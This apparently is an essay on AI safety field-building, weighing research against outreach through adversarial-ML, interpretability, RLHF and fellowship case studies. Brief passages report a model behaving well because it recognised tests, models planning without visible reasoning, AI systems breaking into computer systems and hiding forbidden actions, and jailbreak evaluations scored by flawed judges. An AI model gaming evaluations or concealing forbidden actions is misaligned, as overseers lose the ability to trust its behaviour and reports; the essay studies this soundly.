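We can test both arguments against the long record of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. This was startling because the same classifiers did very well on ordinary photographs.

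The score was also simple. In a common version, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the score is the share of test images that the model still gets right. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ (delta) that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

Here f is the model, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel and shift every pixel at once in whichever direction raises the loss. A student could use this attack to test someone else's defence, or propose a new one, and researchers wrote thousands of papers over the next decade.

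Some researchers had reasons beyond security for studying adversarial robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker can often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. They took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

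Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who became well known for breaking other people's defences, have since given a bleak account of what the decade achieved. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), they and two colleagues, Rando and Zhang, describe defending against tiny pixel changes as a toy problem that researchers have still largely failed to solve. Many papers proposing defences also tested them badly, so the defences looked stronger than they were.

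Work on defending against small pixel changes only partly fits Wentworth's story. The problem was easy to score but extremely hard to solve, and people kept working on it. On a simple reading of the selection argument, they should have given up like Alice. They probably stayed because a new defence could earn a publication before anyone broke it. So a steady supply of publishable results seems to keep researchers on a problem, and a clear score can provide that supply with very little real progress.

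When large language models arrived, many of these researchers moved to them, and Rando and colleagues think the situation then got worse. One popular subject is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful content that the judge misses.

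There is also no natural limit on what attackers can try. They can write prompts of any length, use role-play, or retrain the model if they have its weights. Automatic search found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but people still find stronger attacks on language models than it does, which makes a defence hard to test thoroughly. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

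Rando and colleagues consider the opposite view, that researchers have moved from toy problems to real security problems, which are harder. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. Their advice is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's. They want researchers who seek scientific understanding to return to small, formal problems, because a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vague ones. They want papers about real security to show clear and immediate harm.

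People did learn skills during the decade that they could use elsewhere. Carlini and Javier Rando both work at Anthropic, whose main business is language models, and the same approach to attacking models applies to jailbreaks. But the score attracted many people to one simplified problem and gave them little reason to leave it, and they moved on only when a new kind of model appeared.

### Changes of direction in interpretability

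Interpretability grew from one team to a workshop of several hundred people in six years, but it had critics early on. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a post, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and found most of them unconvincing. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical work.

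Two years later, some of the people who had done most to recruit them changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind said that their team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work directly on safety problems, using whatever method was simplest. Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead" in his introduction to an interview with Nanda.

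The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools for splitting a model's activity into features that a person can name. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt that activity from a limited number of features. The scores improved, but the team admitted that nobody knew what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was never likely, and the team couldn't tell from a slightly smaller error what the tools could be used for.

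The team learned much more from practical tests. They had expected a classifier built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The tools also did badly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge, though they remained useful for discovery. A great many newcomers had copied this line of work, and some had presumably spent a year improving the same uninformative score.

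Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah. If he is right, the worked examples that made the field easy to join also made newcomers slow to question its direction, because they trusted the people who had produced the examples.

Still, the recruits had learned something useful. Nanda and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of bad behaviour fell to zero on Anthropic's usual alignment tests. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in response. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. To do this, the team needed people who were used to looking inside networks, but not a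 full account of how this one worked.

Anthropic's interpretability team has now made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had moved over the past year from trying to fully understand networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what a model is planning. Another is that AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time.

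One of the newer examples of this work is the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool detected cases where the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

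*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the new approach will lead researchers to keep methods that beat benchmarks and drop those that produce understanding. It adds that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words can produce fabricated descriptions. Richard Ngo, who had hoped that curiosity would draw good researchers to the field, replied to the DeepMind team that asking how each project will pay off steers people away from deep discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Ngo fears that the next generation will give up on understanding intelligence before it knows what it has given up. Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes from small improvements.

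The ambitious programme may still be viable too. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion in the image classifier from the *Circuits* articles to ordinary design problems. With better designs and the same training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models too, many of the people who learned about superposition from an elegant toy experiment were drawn into working on a problem that mostly didn't exist.

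So interpretability researchers did correct course, but slowly. More than two years passed between Segerie's post and DeepMind's announcement, and more than three before Lindsey's. That would be quick in most sciences, but it is a long time for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. The people who changed direction were senior staff at two companies with their own models to study. A neuroscientist who joined because they enjoyed tracing circuits, as Olah had once hoped some would, may not want to follow them. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the field's recruits changed direction too.

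### Recruits who make AI more capable

Skills learned in safety research are also very valuable to companies that want more powerful models. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, says that about eight of its alumni work on safety for every one who works on AI capabilities. Nobody appears to have a comparable figure for people who came to the field through papers, since nobody keeps a list of them.

Even the MATS ratio is hard to interpret. Some of the fellows who went into capabilities jobs would have done so anyway, and the fellowship may have made them more careful. People also disagree about which jobs count as safety work. Carlsmith's job at Anthropic would count on almost any list, yet Dai was upset that he took it. Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now runs a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world. Whether he counts as a gain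 or a loss for AI safety depends on what one thinks of Anthropic.

Papers may carry a higher risk than fellowships of attracting people with purely commercial aims, because a fellowship can interview applicants about their motives, while anyone drawn to a paper's problem can start working on it. But few such people would be drawn to a problem that is useless for building better products, so the risk probably varies a lot by subject.

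Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the case people argue about most. Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues published an influential version in 2017. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the system for outputs that the second model rates highly. The research was very legible, with a clear method and striking results. RLHF was a key part of how OpenAI turned a language model into ChatGPT, and so helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers fear.

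Commenting on Dai's post, Wentworth said he worried mainly that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and he gave RLHF as the central example. A model rewarded for answers people like may learn to tell them what they already believe, as in the ELK puzzle.

In a 2023 post on the impact of RLHF, Christiano stood by the work. He argued that it had probably sped up AI only a little, because companies could get much of the benefit from simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, and would have adopted human feedback soon anyway. He didn't claim that every improvement to RLHF helps with alignment.

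Another part of the defence, as Dai understands Christiano, is that researchers must learn to align current models before they can align ones too capable for people to supervise, so the legible problem is a step towards a less legible one. Dai asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on and more valuable.

Nobody can test what would have happened after 2017 without the paper, so claims for and against such research are both hard to verify. One of Dai's readers argued that fear of advancing AI has scared safety researchers away from good practical ideas, and has slowed progress on safety more than it has slowed AI. Another thought the opposite, but admitted that either claim would be hard to study objectively. The effect on recruitment complicates the question further, because if RLHF did bring ChatGPT forward, it also brought forward the event that turned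 Bengio to safety research and came just before the field's fastest growth.

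## Comparing a year of research with a year of outreach

Suppose someone who could do either has a year to spend on a paper or a course. Counting everyone who follows the paper or finishes the course would flatter both, because many of those people were coming anyway. A fairer measure is the number of recruits per staff-year:

R = (N × Δp × s) / Y

Outreach gains N × Δp × s / Y recruits per staff-year, where N is the number of people reached, Δp is the average increase in each person's chance of joining the field, s is the share of joiners who stay, and Y is the number of staff-years (years of full-time work) the outreach takes. For instance, a course that takes two staff-years might reach 100 people and raise their chance of joining from 10% to 15%. If four in five of the joiners stay, the course gains 100 × 0.05 × 0.8 / 2 = 2 recruits per staff-year.

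Research also produces results, which can be valuable even if they attract nobody to the field, so a full comparison has to include that value in the benefits of research.

### BlueDot's hundred careers

The best-known figures for outreach are 80,000 Hours' figures for BlueDot Impact. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, so it credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. That is an average increase of about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of joining for each person BlueDot reached.

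BlueDot has a team of seven, which works out to about 14 careers per person, but over several years of work. Seven people working for five years is 35 staff-years. The true figure may be lower, because BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes a team of five, and its *Who we are* dates the organisation from August 2022. Five people working for four years is 20 staff-years.

The share who stay is also a guess. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that about 80% of earlier alumni of the MATS fellowship went on to work in AI safety, but warns that other programmes may do worse. At 80%, BlueDot gained 2.3 recruits per staff-year if it used 35 staff-years, and 4 if it used 20.

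The 10% is the weakest number because 80,000 Hours chose it for illustration rather than measuring it. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges leaving out alumni who will find safety jobs later, alumni who will eventually leave, and people outside the core team, such as course facilitators. If facilitators did as much work as the core team, both results would halve.

BlueDot's own estimate for a single course is higher. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of the 342 people admitted to the course already worked on AI safety, and 123 did by January 2024. BlueDot compared the newcomers' original career plans with what they did later, read their survey answers, and concluded that about 20 of them would not have been in the field without the course.

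The course cost roughly £150,000, or £440 per student. If a staff-year costs £75,000, that would pay for two staff-years. With 80% of the 20 recruits staying, the course gained eight per staff-year. But ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and someone with no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 could easily have become interested within two years without taking a course. If half of the 20 would have come anyway, the figure drops to four per staff-year.

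The other 85 newcomers already hoped to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot thinks the course got them there sooner. If it saved each of them six months, the field gained more than 40 years of work that a count of recruits leaves out.

### One paper in fifty

Nobody has comparable figures for papers, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a paper takes one staff-year, and one paper in fifty draws thirty people who would not otherwise have joined, while the rest draw none. The average is 0.6 recruits per paper, or 0.48 if 80% stay. That is about a fifth of the lower BlueDot figure.

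The answer depends heavily on the chance of writing the one paper that works:

| Chance that a paper draws thirty people | Recruits who stay, per staff-year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 5 | 4.8 |

A researcher would need about a 1 in 10 chance of success to match BlueDot's 2.3, and a 1 in 6 chance to match its 4. A few people may have odds like that, and Chris Olah's record suggests he is one of them. Most people starting a doctorate probably don't, and they would have trouble finding out whether they do. If the chance is 1 in 50 per paper, someone who writes a paper a year has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten years, and a laboratory that writes fifty papers has a 36% chance of no successes.

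Looking only at successful papers exaggerates how many people research recruits. People who want to show that research recruits tend to point to *Toy Models of Superposition* or the emergent misalignment paper, which they know about because so many others followed them. In the invented example, the famous papers average thirty recruits each, fifty times the average for all papers. A fair test would list every safety paper from a given year, before anyone knew which would become famous, and then trace who entered the field through each. MIRI's "Logical Induction" would be on such a list, along with hundreds of papers that attracted nobody.

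BlueDot is also a success story, whereas Arkose had to close, and 80,000 Hours warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. If two programmes in three recruited nobody and the third did as well as BlueDot, outreach would average about 0.8 recruits per staff-year. That is still more than the 0.48 for research, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to mean much.

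### The multiplier argument

Field-builders usually argue from a simpler calculation. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal imagines someone who can spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Recruiting the friend nearly doubles what the person achieves over a lifetime. Bergal says the comparison depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people as talented as themselves.

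We can add both conditions to the comparison by measuring everything in years of the chooser's own research. A year of research is worth 1, plus whatever its recruits do. Each recruit does h years of useful work, and each of those years is worth a fraction q of the chooser's. Then:

value of a year of research = 1 + 0.48hq

value of a year of outreach = 2.3hq

These are the results if recruits are half as productive as the person choosing, so that q is 0.5:

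| Useful years per recruit | Year of research | Year of outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 11.4 |

A year of outreach is worth more than a year of research if each recruit does a little over a year of useful work. An exceptional researcher, whose typical recruit is a tenth as productive, would need each recruit to work for at least five and a half years. So the better someone's research is than other people's, the weaker the multiplier argument is for them.

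Bergal directs the argument at the many recent hires in research and policy who she thinks would do more good building capacity. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told her he didn't know how many of them had the ability to do that work, but that anyone who did should strongly consider it.

How much a research organisation loses when such a person leaves depends on who would replace them. Kairos and Constellation (2026) report in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while for other jobs often no more than five applicants meet the basic requirements, even when hundreds apply. If that is right, the next researcher in line is probably nearly as good. But 80,000 Hours says there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for AI safety jobs, in which case the loss could be large. All three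 organisations do field-building, and none has published the hiring data that would settle the question.

Replacement also affects the recruits. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a new hire adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If employers could have filled half of the jobs just as well without these recruits, BlueDot's 2.3 falls to about 1.1. The same correction applies to people who come through papers.

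### Why each needs the other

The multiplier argument for outreach can't hold for everyone at once, because no research would get done if everyone recruited. Adding up recruits and results also treats them as independent, but a newcomer usually needs a mentor and a problem to work on before producing anything.

A minimum function is a simple way to show this. Let A be the number of able applicants each year, M the number of mentors, c the number of newcomers each can train, P the number of good problems ready for a beginner, and k the number of people who can usefully work on each. The number of newcomers that the field can train in a year is then:

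T = min(A, cM, kP)

Suppose there are 300 able applicants, 40 mentors who can each take four newcomers (160 places in total), and 100 problems that can each occupy two people.

| Change | Applicants | Places with mentors | Places on problems | Newcomers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| Twice as many applicants | 600 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| Twice as many problems | 300 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
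| Twice as many mentors | 300 | 320 | 200 | 200 |
| Twice as many mentors and problems | 300 | 320 | 400 | 300 |

In this example, neither a recruitment drive nor a better list of problems would add researchers. Extra mentors would, until the problems ran out. In practice the limits are less strict, because good software lets some people learn with little help and a determined newcomer can come up with a problem. But the example shows why a programme that once recruited well may stop adding researchers, even if its courses haven't got worse.

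Mentors do seem to be scarce. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who told him that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision, relying most on references from colleagues who have worked with the candidate, and many promising juniors never get in. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, wrote in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and they choose their own fellows.

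Research fellowships may be about to make the shortage worse. Kairos and Constellation expect them to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said in October that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full time on making AI go well, so fellowships may train nearly as many people in a year as work in the whole field. At four fellows per mentor, they would need at least 500 mentors, or at least a sixth of the field.

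The count of fellows is probably too high, though. Kairos and Constellation extrapolated partly from data that end in late 2024. They also say that one person usually does several programmes in turn, and each programme would count that person again. Żurek adds that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to explain if mentors are generally scarce. Some of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so they may be turning away people who could do the work, or there may be fewer able applicants than the totals suggest.

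BlueDot thinks the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. The field would have to more than double every year to get there, so most of its members would always have less than a year's experience. Outreach could perhaps find that many people, but it is hard to see who would train them.

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most practical answer, which is that researchers should spend more of their own time on capacity-building. An experienced researcher who spends a day a week supervising four students adds to the scarcest input in the formula and still has four days for research. Someone who leaves research to organise a course mainly adds applicants.

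### What worked in bioethics

Older fields also grew by combining scholarship with ordinary field-building. Muehlhauser found that methods such as courses, professorships, research centres, workshops and fellowships often work. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

Bioethics, his most thorough case, had both. In the 1960s and 1970s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Foundations paid for two centres where philosophers, theologians and others could work on them full time. The second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts, the bioethicists had already been working on these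 questions.

In a 1972 survey of American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Teachers needed a textbook, and early members of the Kennedy Institute had written one, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The new courses would have had little to use without this scholarship, but they also taught the bioethicists' approach to far more doctors than would otherwise have learned it.

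Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much they achieved. Like a list of famous papers, his evidence is also likely to overrepresent successes, because he found many of his cases in collections of philanthropic successes. Those collections would be unlikely to include a field that had workshops and fellowships but still disappeared, so "often work" may be too generous.

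### Redwood Research and MATS

Shlegeris contrasted Redwood and MATS as two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. Redwood hires researchers and does research, while MATS, which began as a part-time project by Stanford students, finds mentors for other people. Shlegeris now thinks it would have been badly wrong to advise those students to do research instead, although the advice would have been reasonable at the time, as would doubting that students could do much for a field by organising it. He told Bergal that MATS has helped to produce "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists".

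MATS says that in four years it has supported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, and that its fellows have co-written over 150 papers. About a tenth of its alumni have helped found organisations, including Apollo Research.

This record is impressive, but MATS owes part of it to organisations that put research first. Its mentors come from places such as Redwood, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they can teach because they have done research. Redwood benefits in return, since Adam Kaufman did MATS there and stayed on as staff. There would have been nobody to mentor the fellows if every organisation had copied MATS, though many fellows might have waited much longer for a first project if every organisation had copied Redwood instead.

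We also don't know how much of the record MATS caused. In an alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and "possibly" is a weak answer. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found their own way into the field, in which case the record partly reflects MATS's skill at choosing people.

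Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. The programmes already score their applicants, so each could compare the people who just got in with those who just missed out, and see how many in each group work on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be about equally able, so any large difference would be due to the programme.

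Selection seems imprecise enough for this to work. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that such a study would miss what matters most. A typical cohort there has 15 people, and the best three often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The programme's effect on those three can't be measured by comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th. Asked about the same problem by another commenter, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in the field anyway. Both could be right, in which case a programme might look very successful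 but make most of its difference to people near the bottom of the list.

Kidd defends MATS by saying that it mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster. By that standard, a fellow who would have arrived two years later without it counts as a success, although a count of who ends up in the field would show no effect.

### If powerful AI is only a few years away

In the formula, short timelines favour direct research because its results count as soon as the work is finished, while recruits need time to learn. If powerful AI arrives in two years and newcomers take a year to become useful, each recruit does at most a year of useful work, and a year of research is worth about as much as a year of outreach. With five years left, outreach is worth much more.

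The comparison depends heavily on how long newcomers take to do useful work. One comment on Bergal's post said that many people, including some university students, do so within a year of getting involved. Kairos and Constellation also think that motivated juniors learn fast enough for training them to produce a net benefit in under three years. This is much faster than in the older sciences, where people took one and a half to five years to publish. But those sciences had no programmes that paid newcomers to do a three-month project with an expert.

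Short timelines weaken the case for recruiting through a paper more than the case for recruiting through a fellowship, because a paper's readers have to find it, decide that it matters, learn the methods and perhaps look for a mentor. The first follow-ups to Emergent misalignment appeared within four months, but they came mostly from people who were already trained. A researcher who expects powerful AI in two years may have good reason to write a paper for its result, but much less reason to write it to attract recruits.

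AI can also make a recruit less valuable. Another reader of Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Teichman's interviewees expected that within two to five years, organisations would need fewer juniors to run experiments. They said experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice bad code that juniors often accept.

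That would lower q for most newcomers and raise it for the few who can choose good problems. It would also make each mentor's time more valuable, since newcomers find judgment about problems hardest to learn alone. But if AI systems soon do most of the research, a year spent on an ordinary paper loses value too.

The reader who made the guess about newcomers agreed that it applies much less to policy and communication. Another reader argued that most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research papers. If that is right, whether recruits can outdo an AI at experiments is less of a concern than the fact that research fellowships will train several times as many people this year as all other fellowships combined.
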